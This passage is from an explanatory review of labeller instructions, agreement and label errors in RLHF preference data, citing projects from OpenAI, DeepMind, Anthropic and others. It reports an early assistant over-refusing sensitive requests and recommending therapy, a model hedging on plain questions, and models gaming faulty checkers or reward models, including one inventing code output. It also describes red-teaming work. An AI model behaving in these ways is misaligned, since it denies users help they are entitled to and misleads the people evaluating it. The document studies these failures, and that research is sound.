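Displayed numbers had a large effect even though labellers were free to ignore them. Requesters couldn't use this method in practice, because calculating the numbers requires knowing what everything is worth, which the labels are supposed to reveal. But the result suggests that any figure an interface shows next to an answer, such as an automatic quality score, could also influence labellers.

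Training also worked within the same game, and it made people more decisive. The control group answered "can't tell" 27 times in 500 comparisons, compared with 3 times for those trained on the score and 9 for those trained on regret. However, the trained groups also saw a different question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so training may not explain all of the effect.

Changing the question is the cheapest method, but it had the weakest effect. It significantly changed people's choices only when the new question asked about immediate outcomes. Its effects were also hard to predict. In a follow-up game where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up. Instead, the question moved people significantly towards regret, which in that game meant judging the decision and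 ignoring luck. The researchers had chosen their wordings by voting among themselves, and this result suggests a pilot would have been a better guide.

The groups in the training and question experiments were very small, and the significance tests treated each choice as a separate data point, although each person made about 50. The researchers also removed many people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The direction of the larger effects is believable, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

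#### Where the training failed

People who had learned the regret rule in the delivery game didn't apply it more than the control group did in a second game, which involved a spaceship. They found it harder to concentrate than people who had learned the score rule, and felt less able to work out the quantity their rule used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning two games and a difficult calculation wore them out. They also had less room to improve, because the control group already chose in line with regret 73% of the time. The result in the second game matters more to a requester than the success in the first, because labellers usually have to apply their training to items the trainers haven't seen.

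The other failure came when the researchers used the labels to learn the values of coins, moves and the goal. People trained to use the score so far followed that rule well, but a program that assumed the rule learned worse values from their choices than from the control group's. This is probably because most pairs contained two paths with the same number of moves, which can't show whether moving is good or bad. If each move in the example earned a point instead of losing one, A would score 6 and B would score 3, so the gap would still be 3 and the labels would look the same. But a van that earns points by moving has a reason to drive around forever and never reach the goal.

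Comparing a path that reaches the goal early with one that doesn't can settle the question. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, labelled by the rule itself, the learned values improved for every group. Better instructions can't make up for pairs that leave out information the program needs.

In most of the other experiments, the values learned from labels were better when the labels came from people the researchers had tried to influence, even in some cases where those people's choices had barely changed. The researchers judged this by comparing graphs, without a statistical test, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that people's choices changed.

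### Measuring preferences or telling people what to prefer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods leave what people value unchanged and affect only how they express it. That's plausible for the delivery game, because the researchers fixed the values in advance, told everyone what they were, and could check the result against them. When people judge whether a chatbot's reply is kind, there are no values set in advance to check against. If training changes their choices, the requester can't tell whether they are expressing the same values more clearly or have adopted the trainer's.

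The researchers surveyed people in the training experiment on how often they agreed that the better path was the one their rule favoured, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for the score so far. Regret training seems mostly to have sharpened a judgement that people were already making, while score training got people to give answers they often disagreed with.

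The score labels can still be useful. "Which path has the highest score so far?" is a clear question, and someone who answers "A" can still prefer B. A program can learn from the answer if it treats it as a report about the score. It would be a mistake to call the answer a preference, for example by citing these labels as evidence that people like vans that collect coins and drive away from the goal.

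The same distinction applies to instructions for judging chatbots. Telling labellers to judge a half-finished program by whether it can still become a good one clarifies the question. Telling them to prefer short replies decides a matter of taste for them, which is appropriate when a company wants its own standard applied but not when a study is meant to find out what users like. Both instructions will probably make labellers agree more, so higher agreement can't show whether an instruction clarified the question or supplied the answer.

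A requester can check whether the training taught labellers what to prefer by asking them how often they disagree with the rule, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. The requester could also show the finished model's behaviour to people who never had the training. If they like it less than the behaviour of a model trained on ordinary preferences, the training probably did teach labellers what to prefer.

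## What labellers were told in language-model projects

Most of the experiments described so far changed one part of a task and measured the effect. Companies that train language models have published few such experiments, but some have described how they instructed their labellers, how often the labellers agreed and what went wrong. The fullest accounts date from 2019 to 2022, and they're still worth reading because later projects kept many of the same methods.

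### Summaries that copied the text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

The written instructions were only a few lines per task. The researchers told labellers that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, while a bad one includes information that isn't in the text. They also labelled about 100 example comparisons (about 50 for the style tasks) and relied on these to convey the rest.

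The researchers left quality control to the contractor, Scale AI. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labellers, collected items on which several of them agreed, and used these as hidden tests for a larger group of freelancers. It also sometimes checked labels against the researchers' own. Freelancers passed the tests by matching the trusted labellers, so if those labellers had all misread the description in the same way, the tests would have rewarded the same misreading.

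Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labellers even preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The researchers concluded that the labellers' idea of quality differed from the one the researchers had in mind.

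One explanation is that the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. A labeller who conscientiously rejected inaccurate summaries would have ended up choosing copies. The researchers also suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. A rule against copying would have fixed that omission in the instructions, but labellers in a hurry might have found another shortcut.

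The pace of the work made such problems harder to catch. The model kept training while labels came in, so Scale had to return them quickly. By the time it identified a bad labeller, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

The labellers also had no way to report a problem. A coding error once reversed the reward, so the model learned to write whatever labellers rated worst. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They later suggested letting any labeller stop the process.

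### Closer contact with labellers

A year later, several of the same researchers returned to the Reddit task with a different approach. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, aimed for summaries that were good by their own judgement, and hired labellers because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. This is a clear case of what Coyne calls extension. Their procedure became stricter during the project, but it generally went like this:

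1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labellers, discussed their disagreements and then drafted the instructions.
2. New labellers did paid training on a shared set of items. For some items, they saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
3. Labellers then worked through large batches of comparisons, and the researchers retrained the model between batches.
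4. Each labeller got 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show people where they differed.
5. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room, during office hours and sometimes on a video call.

Before reading the original post, labellers also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This can reveal problems that someone who already knows the story would miss. For example, "my sister told my mum she was moving out" doesn't make clear who is moving, but someone who has read the post already knows.

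The instructions listed six qualities, roughly from most to least important: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness and matching its style. They gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another and told labellers that they would learn to do this through practice and feedback. Another team that copied the six qualities but skipped the feedback could easily get different labels, because part of the standard was never written down.

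The researchers also checked for drift, a gradual change in how labellers judge. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one unchanging model. If labellers had started choosing the human-written summaries more or less often, that would probably have meant their standards had changed, but the share stayed roughly constant. This check takes little effort and doesn't need gold labels, but it would miss a change that affected both kinds of summary equally.

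The new project also casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis. Labellers again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and this time the researchers checked the comparisons themselves and generally agreed. The 2019 labellers' preference for opening sentences may therefore have been reasonable for news, because the human-written summaries weren't very good. On Reddit posts, simple copying did badly with the new labellers. The researchers had also filtered the Reddit data for quality, so better-trained labellers and better human-written summaries could both have contributed to the change.

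### Helpful, truthful and harmless

Labellers can check a summary against the original text, but users can ask a chatbot for almost anything. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues wrote for their 40 contractors therefore had to cover stories, advice and factual questions as well as summaries. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, scored each output from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice.

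The researchers chose labellers who tended to agree with them. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for at least about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings. The researchers also answered labellers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and rewrote instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent.

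Their order of priorities changed during the project. While collecting training data, they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. A labeller could still favour the more helpful output, but only if it met three conditions:

- It was much more helpful than the other.
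- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task wasn't in a high-stakes area, such as medical or legal advice.

Under the final instructions, a labeller should prefer the blunt, correct reply in the earlier painkiller example to the friendly one with the wrong dose, because medical advice is high-stakes. Under the training priorities, a labeller could reasonably pick the friendly reply, though another might object that a wrong dose isn't helpful. Two careful people, one labelling for training and one for the evaluation, could therefore follow their instructions and give the same pair opposite labels.

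The researchers knew about this conflict. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and they hadn't yet decided which ones. They said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, so the evaluation measured the model against a standard that its training labels didn't fully reflect.

The researchers also told labellers to reward humility about what is known, which may be why the finished model sometimes hedged when a question had a plain answer. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect that labellers rewarded cautious answers and that the reward model learned to do the same. They didn't train a model without the instruction, so this remains a guess, though a plausible one. Labellers who are told to reward humility, but not that it applies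 only when the answer is uncertain, have to work out that condition themselves.

#### Narrower questions

Early on, the researchers asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but labellers could not answer without speculating about how somebody would use it. An insulting sentence, for example, is harmful in a customer service chat but useful for training a filter that detects insults. The researchers dropped the question and instead asked about things a labeller can see in the text, such as sexual content or contempt for a protected group.

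Ziegler and colleagues had already recommended narrower questions. They found it hard to choose consistently between four summaries that each had a different fault, so they suggested asking labellers to describe a problem instead. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst might still agree that each fault is real.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. They wrote rules for it and asked labellers about one rule at a time. If a rule says that the chatbot must not claim to have a body, a labeller who judges only that rule doesn't have to decide whether a charming reply makes up for breaking it. The requester can also see which rules the model breaks.

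Rules still need interpretation, and Glaese et al. consulted colleagues about legal rules and toxic language. The method can also be expensive, since checking 1,000 replies against 20 rules would take 20,000 judgements unless the requester asks only about rules that a reply is likely to break. When two replies each break a different rule, separate answers don't show which reply is better, so the requester still has to decide how much each rule counts.

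### Leaving more to labellers' judgement

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach for an early assistant, mostly letting crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

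Each worker chatted with the model and saw two possible replies at every turn. In one version of the task, the worker asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red teaming, the worker tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

The workers had more guidance than this description suggests. A pop-up gave basic instructions, and the helpfulness version linked to a page of worked examples with comments. The comments on one example, about introducing a new dog to the family cat, criticise a reply that makes up a statistic and another in which the chatbot claims to have a son who is good with animals. The researchers also messaged about 30 regular workers daily on Slack, a messaging service, where they discussed difficult cases.

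The crowd was also small, and at an early stage roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers picked regular workers for the quality and variety of their conversations, because they expected people who wrote well to judge well too. They didn't select anyone by agreement. This may be a good way to find interesting prompts, but 20 people whom one company picked for their writing are a narrow group. If they shared a preference for long replies, for example, there were few other workers whose judgments could offset it.

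#### A warning that didn't work

The page of examples included a warning that the model often made up websites, and instructions for workers to view any link with great suspicion and to check specific factual claims. Workers still often preferred replies with dead links, which they could have detected with one click.

Some workers may never have followed the link to the page, or may have started before the page existed. Clicking also takes time, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, the site that supplied most of the data, paid workers by the task instead of by the hour. The paper says the researchers didn't expect much fact-checking. If labellers sensed this, they had a written instruction to check and an unwritten one to keep moving. More text wouldn't have solved that problem, but a button marked "I opened the link and it works" might have.

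#### A clear question that collected the wrong data

In red teaming, the reply a worker chose became part of the conversation, so choosing the worse reply each time led the chat further into bad behaviour. This helped find the model's weaknesses, but the labels mostly showed which of two bad replies was worse. Beyond the first turn, they gave little information about what an excellent reply to a dangerous request would look like.

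The easiest way for a model to score well on such requests was to refuse. Early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers had wanted more skilful replies, such as explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and advised other teams to have workers choose the better reply.

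In early versions of the task, the researchers asked people to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful reply. Some workers found this confusing and made mistakes. Asking them to pick the worse reply fits better with trying to break the model and probably gave cleaner labels, but these weren't much use when workers were answering the wrong question. One person could instead provoke the model while another, who isn't trying to break anything, picks the better reply.

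#### Why agreement was a poor check

Bai and colleagues also tried having workers review one another's conversations, but found that agreement between the worker who had the conversation and the reviewer was a poor measure of quality. Workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because it was harder to choose between the replies. Dismissing workers with low scores would have removed some of those collecting the most useful data and taught the rest to stick to easy subjects.

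### Comparing the agreement figures

It's tempting to line up the agreement figures from these projects and conclude that the closest supervision worked best.

| Project | How labellers learned the standard | Who answered their questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Short instructions and about 100 examples | Mainly the contractor |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Instructions, paid training with explained answers, regular feedback | The researchers and other labellers |
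| Ouyang and colleagues | Screening, training, detailed instructions | The researchers |
| Bai and colleagues | Basic instructions, a page of examples, their own judgement | The researchers, for regular workers |

The raw percentages can't be compared because labellers in 2019 chose among four outputs and would have agreed 25% of the time by guessing, while labellers choosing between two would have agreed 50% of the time. The kappa formula, with chance set at 25% or 50%, puts the percentages on one scale. The calculation assumes that a guesser is equally likely to choose any option, and it ignores ties.

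| Project | Who was compared | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit | Researcher and labeller | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit | Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, one subset | Researcher and labeller | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | Researcher and labeller | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, one subset | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
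| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labellers who made training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labellers who didn't | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and labeller | About 63% | 0.26 |

The 38% figure comes from the 2019 paper's appendix. The main text gives 46%, which the appendix lists as agreement between two labellers. Using 46% would raise the corrected figure to 0.28, still far below the later project's.

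The first two projects make the best comparison, because both used Reddit posts and involved several of the same researchers. After correction, the researchers agreed with one another about equally in both years (0.48 and 0.46), so the judgements were probably about equally hard. Agreement between researchers and labellers rose from 0.17 to around 0.5, which is good evidence that the new procedure brought labellers closer to what the researchers wanted.

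Comparing the two projects doesn't show which part of the procedure was responsible for the difference. Between them, the researchers lengthened the instructions, explained the answers in training, gave regular feedback, dismissed weak labellers, slowed the pace and reduced the choice from four summaries to two. Feedback and dismissal seem at least as likely as the longer instructions to have been responsible, since both directly favoured people who agreed with the researchers.

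The 77% figure also doesn't mean that labellers understood the task better than the researchers did. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so the gap could easily be chance. When they discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion therefore resolved much of the original disagreement, although some researchers may have given way to colleagues as well as corrected mistakes.

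#### Hard items or weak instructions

Anthropic's 63% is lower than OpenAI's figure, apparently because Anthropic left workers to their own judgement. The 63% comes from about 320 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference.

But the items being compared could explain Anthropic's lower figure. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest kind of comparison and 65% on the hardest, which was between two summaries from the same highly trained model. That 15-point difference, among the same people using the same standard, is larger than the gap between Anthropic's figure and either of the researcher–labeller figures in the 2020 project. Open-ended conversation may well be harder to judge than a summary of a short post. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their 320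 comparisons were an unlucky sample, because their preference model predicted workers' choices less accurately on these than on the full test set.

Agreement can also fall as models get better, even if the instructions stay the same. Anthropic's final preference model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on replies from its first model and 67% on replies from its latest ones. As the replies improve, the difference between them shrinks. A requester who sees agreement drop during a project should look at the replies being compared before rewriting the instructions.

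In the figures from Ouyang and colleagues, labellers who had passed the screening test agreed with one another less often than a second group who hadn't taken it, so it would be misleading to credit a project's agreement to its screening. The figures don't show that screening lowers agreement, because the two groups may have judged different comparisons and the test mainly selected for sensitivity to harmful content.

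Labellers' own opinion of the instructions isn't a reliable guide either, because two people can both find instructions clear but understand them differently. All 19 people who answered a voluntary survey by Ouyang and colleagues said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, yet labellers who made the training data disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

None of these projects randomly assigned labellers different instructions. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the labels and the finished model.

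### Instructions in 2025 and 2026

Developers now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, which could also serve as instructions for labellers. When OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, it said that researchers and labellers would use the document as guidelines for creating RLHF data. OpenAI hadn't yet used that version, but had based parts of it on material from earlier labelling work. It also planned to have models learn directly from the document, which a later section covers.

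A published specification shows outsiders the standard a company wants labellers to apply, but it leaves out much of what labellers need. It describes a good answer, while labellers often have to choose between two flawed ones. If one reply is slightly dishonest and the other slightly rude, they need to know which fault is worse. A rule such as the three conditions in Ouyang and colleagues' final instructions can settle that. Labellers also need to know when to skip an item, whether to check facts and how to handle ties. A company's stated plan to use a specification also doesn't show what its contractors see on their screens.

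The NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer3-Preference went further in 2025 by releasing the labellers' actual instructions with the data. But the release didn't include the contractors' training, and the published agreement figure covers only the filtered data. The 2020 summarisation paper reported how labellers were trained, how often they agreed with the researchers and how often the researchers agreed with one another. Readers need all of this to interpret the labels.

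#### People doing the work

The workforce has changed since OpenAI hired 40 contractors. In 2025, Nieman Lab reported on journalists working through Outlier, a platform launched in 2023 by Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Some were early in their careers and others had more than a decade of experience. Several had turned to Outlier because staff jobs and freelance assignments were becoming scarce. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, published in 2026, quotes a reporter who had worked for Meta and compared AI to a car fuelled by humans.

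Hiring journalists makes sense if a requester wants labellers who notice unclear writing and unsupported claims. But journalists also bring their own professional standards. An editor who has spent ten years cutting copy may prefer the shorter of two replies even if no rule says to, and a teacher may prefer the one that explains more. Skilled labellers still need instructions because their standards can differ from the requester's.

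Team size is probably the bigger difference. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could communicate closely with people who did the work full-time. By 2026, some OpenAI projects had more than 10,000 contractors. If each labeller asked one question a week, two researchers could answer all the questions from a team of 40 in an afternoon. With a team of 10,000, most answers would have to come from the written instructions, or from supervisors at the contracting firm who may never have spoken to the researchers.

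Most respondents to the union-backed survey mentioned earlier said they regularly lacked adequate training for their tasks. This result is hard to compare with that of the 19 satisfied labellers of 2022, because the two surveys asked different questions and reached people in different ways. Both results could be accurate, since the 2022 labellers were a small group in regular contact with the researchers who wrote the rules, while a freelancer on a large platform may have only the written rules to work from.

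## How labelling errors affect the trained model

Random labelling errors largely cancel out if there are enough comparisons. But if most labellers misread a rule in the same way, the model can learn the misreading.

### Random errors

Suppose a labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability p, and slips reverse a random fraction e of the recorded comparisons. The data shows A winning when the labeller prefers A and the label survives, or prefers B and the label flips. The total is

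(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Suppose response A should win 80% of comparisons with response B, but labellers record the wrong winner 20% of the time. A then wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. The score gap that best fits the data shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still ranks higher. Collecting more data helps, though the requester needs nearly four times as many labels to be as sure of the order as they would be without the errors.

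More data can't restore the true size of the score gap between two answers, but knowing the error rate can. If a fifth of labels are flipped and an answer wins 68% of comparisons, its true win rate is (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds a correction for a known flip rate into training. Without a correction, strong preferences shrink most. At the same flip rate, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, so a score gap of 3 falls to about 1.2.

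### A misread rule

Now suppose a tenth of the prompts are medical questions, and the requester wants labellers to prefer the reply with the correct dose. Most labellers take "better" to mean "friendlier". They give the right label on 95% of the other prompts but only 30% of the medical ones. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%, or 88.5%, which looks high.

A reward model that can distinguish medical questions from others will learn to score the friendlier, less accurate reply higher on medical questions. More labels of the same kind make this reversal more certain. The table assumes that the model learns the majority preference among the labels in each category.

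| Prompts | Labels that are right | Model's agreement with new labels from the same labellers | Model's agreement with correct gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other (90%) | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Medical (10%) | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| All | 88.5% | 92.5% | 90% |

Developers often test a reward model on labels they held back from training. This model would score 92.5% on that test, while a model with the right preference on every prompt would score only 88.5%, so a developer who relied on the test would pick the model that gets every medical question wrong.

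Checking the held-back labels by category would show lower agreement on medical questions, but 70% agreement could also mean that those questions are hard. Gold labels would reveal the reversal, and 20 medical items would be enough to notice such a large error, as long as the requester picks some gold items from every category. It is sensible to base the initial list of categories on the rules in the instructions, because misreading a rule affects the cases it covers.

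The reversal happens only if the model can tell medical questions from the rest. Otherwise it would learn one preference for all prompts, and that preference would match the correct majority of labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for simple models whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. Such a model learns only the label errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of label sources have the same average squared error of 5, but the trained model's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Li and Cai also show that disagreement between label sources can't reveal an error that all the sources share, however much unlabelled data the developer has, so finding it requires some correct labels.

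### Experiments with random errors

Most researchers who study labelling errors take an existing dataset and flip some of its labels at random. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with about 20,000 comparisons, then used them to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO). A reward model from another team then compared this model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The table shows how often each model won, so 50% means no difference.

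| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Correction using the true flip rate | Separate weight for each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

The last column gives results for Luo and colleagues' method, which gives less weight to labels that the partly trained model contradicts. It did as well with 30% of labels flipped as with none, even though it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels. At least half of the labels it flagged were ones the researchers hadn't flipped. It also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped, so part of its advantage comes from something other than handling the added errors, possibly from handling errors already in the data.

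The damage from random errors grows faster as they become more common. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found that raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped somewhat at a 45% error rate. They concluded that the rate of errors matters but the type doesn't. However, all three types they tested were unsystematic, so the conclusion doesn't cover errors from labellers misreading the rules.

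#### Damage that accuracy doesn't show

Labelling errors can make a reward model's scores less useful while barely changing its accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference data after swapping up to 50% of the labels. With 10% swapped, accuracy on unaltered test labels fell by 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were swapped for one with 2 billion.

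Wu then tested the practical effect of the smaller gap by measuring how well each reward model picks the best of several answers. Each model chose from up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on unswapped labels graded the choices. The model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than random. The scores it gave its choices still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

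Wu's percentages cover only the errors added by swapping labels, and the original labels already had many. In another part of the study, 50 people judged a selection of test pairs and agreed with the original labels only 56.1% of the time.

Which labels are wrong also matters. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is surprising, because a wrong label on a clear-cut pair ought to pull the scores further in the wrong direction, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, it's a problem for requesters, because labellers are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly argues that real errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, a pattern that random flipping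 doesn't imitate.

Even random errors can affect some categories of question more than others. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomising a quarter of the labels lowered a reward model's average accuracy on the RewardBench test from 84.3% to 80.4%. Accuracy on safety questions held up well even with heavier noise, probably because the better answer was more obvious. An average across categories would overstate the damage to safety questions and understate it elsewhere.

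### Experiments with systematic errors

Fewer researchers have tested errors that follow a pattern. The most direct comparison with random errors is in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), where small models learned from their own answers to problems with increasingly long numbers. The models coped with random errors in up to 80% of the labels, but they did worse when trained on their own mistakes, which followed patterns, than on random mistakes at about the same rate.

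Luo and colleagues found the same in a simulation where they knew the true preference. They measured error as the angle between the learned preference and the true one. With correct labels the error was about 0.15. Random flips raised it to 0.38, and flips tied to an irrelevant feature of the answers raised it to 0.59. Their correction method, which had worked well on the language model's random flips, reduced the 0.59 only to 0.57.

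The medical example suggests why. The method favours the partly trained model's predictions over labels that contradict them. If the model has already learned to prefer the friendlier reply, the method would discount the 30% of labels that are right, because they contradict the model.

#### Errors that training seeks out

Systematic errors can also grow during reinforcement learning, because training reinforces whatever outputs earn a high score. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with an automatic checker they had deliberately made faulty.

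| Fault in the checker | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate |
| Rejected correct answers in one common format | The same, because the model learned to avoid the format |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapsed to almost zero |

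The last model began writing code and inventing the code's output, rather than just adding the word "python" to its usual working. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which faults would do the most harm, because a fault's trigger can be rare at first and become common once the model learns that using it earns reward.

These checkers were programs, not people, but a reward model that has learned a misreading from labellers affects training in the same way. If labellers wrongly favour friendly medical replies, training encourages the language model to produce more of them, including kinds that the labellers never saw and might have rejected.

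#### From a slight leaning to a fixed habit

Even a weak preference can affect the trained model if labellers share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined training data in which people chose the reply with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had any. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward gap of less than 0.2, but even a small bonus for jargon decides every comparison between otherwise equal replies. When the researchers rewrote replies to add jargon and little else, reward models trained on this data disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs.

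People chose replies with lists or similar formatting 65.5% of the time in the training data, while reward models chose them 89.5% of the time in the rewritten pairs. This large gap is weaker evidence that the models exaggerate a human preference, because the two figures come from different replies. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' preference for formatting mostly matched people's.

Labellers' working conditions could also give them a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress might push many labellers' choices in the same direction, for example towards replies that offer immediate emotional support. They propose ways to test this but haven't yet shown that it happens.

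Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that when labels were shifted in a consistent way, average RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, close to the original 84.3%. A consistent shift probably leaves most answers in the same order. Errors harm a model when they change which answer is rated higher, as happened to models trained on questions that copied a phrase from the instructions.

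### Changing how people label

If better instructions improve labels, they should also improve the reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of reward models. They started with a trained reward model, had people label more data in one of three ways, trained the model further, and measured its average score on a set of benchmarks.

| What labellers had | Score | Gain over the starting model | Gain over the row above |
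|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | – | – |
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a guideline and other information about each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The published gains of 0.4, 1.1 and 3.2 points are all relative to the starting model. Labelling without a guideline gained 0.4 points, so the guideline accounts for only 0.7 of the 1.1 points.

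Even the remaining 0.7-point gain may not come from the guideline. Labellers saw the guideline, which a language model wrote separately for each pair, together with the type of task, the qualities users would want, and notes on how objective and controversial the choice was. Each set-up also used a different set of pairs. Liu and colleagues had checked beforehand that models trained on the three sets got similar scores, but these scores differed by up to 0.6 points, nearly as much as the gain.

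The 2.1-point gain from the full procedure is harder to explain away, but that procedure combined written principles and task-specific rules with tools for checking facts and running code. The tools help with difficult items and the rules with ambiguous ones, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The same people worked in all three set-ups, so practice could also have contributed if they used the full procedure last. The results show that the way people label can noticeably improve a reward model, but not how much written instructions add.

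### Larger models and more data

Random labelling errors matter somewhat less as models and datasets grow. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model instead of people to label up to 300,000 comparisons, with enough randomness to change about a third of the labels. Smaller reward models trained on this data kept getting better at picking good answers as the number of comparisons grew.

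However, they improved very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, matching the gain from increasing 600 comparisons to 300,000 would mean increasing the number again to about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fits some of the noisy results just as well and gives 150 million. At the price of human labels, paying for fewer errors per label would soon be better value than paying for more labels.

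Larger models may also be less affected by random labelling errors. Wu's larger model tolerated about twice as many swapped labels as the smaller one before its score gap halved, although the two also differed in design. Like nearly all the models in these experiments, both are tiny compared with current commercial ones.

The reply is much weaker for shared errors. Luo and colleagues point out that the proportion of wrong labels doesn't shrink as a dataset grows. A larger model may sometimes do worse because it can recognise narrower categories. If labellers misread a rule about medical questions, a small model that can't tell those questions from others might apply the correct majority preference to all of them, while a larger one learns the wrong preference for medical questions. This follows from Li and Cai's reasoning, but they proved it only for simple models, and nobody seems to have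 tested it by training models of different sizes on labels that reflect the same misread rule.

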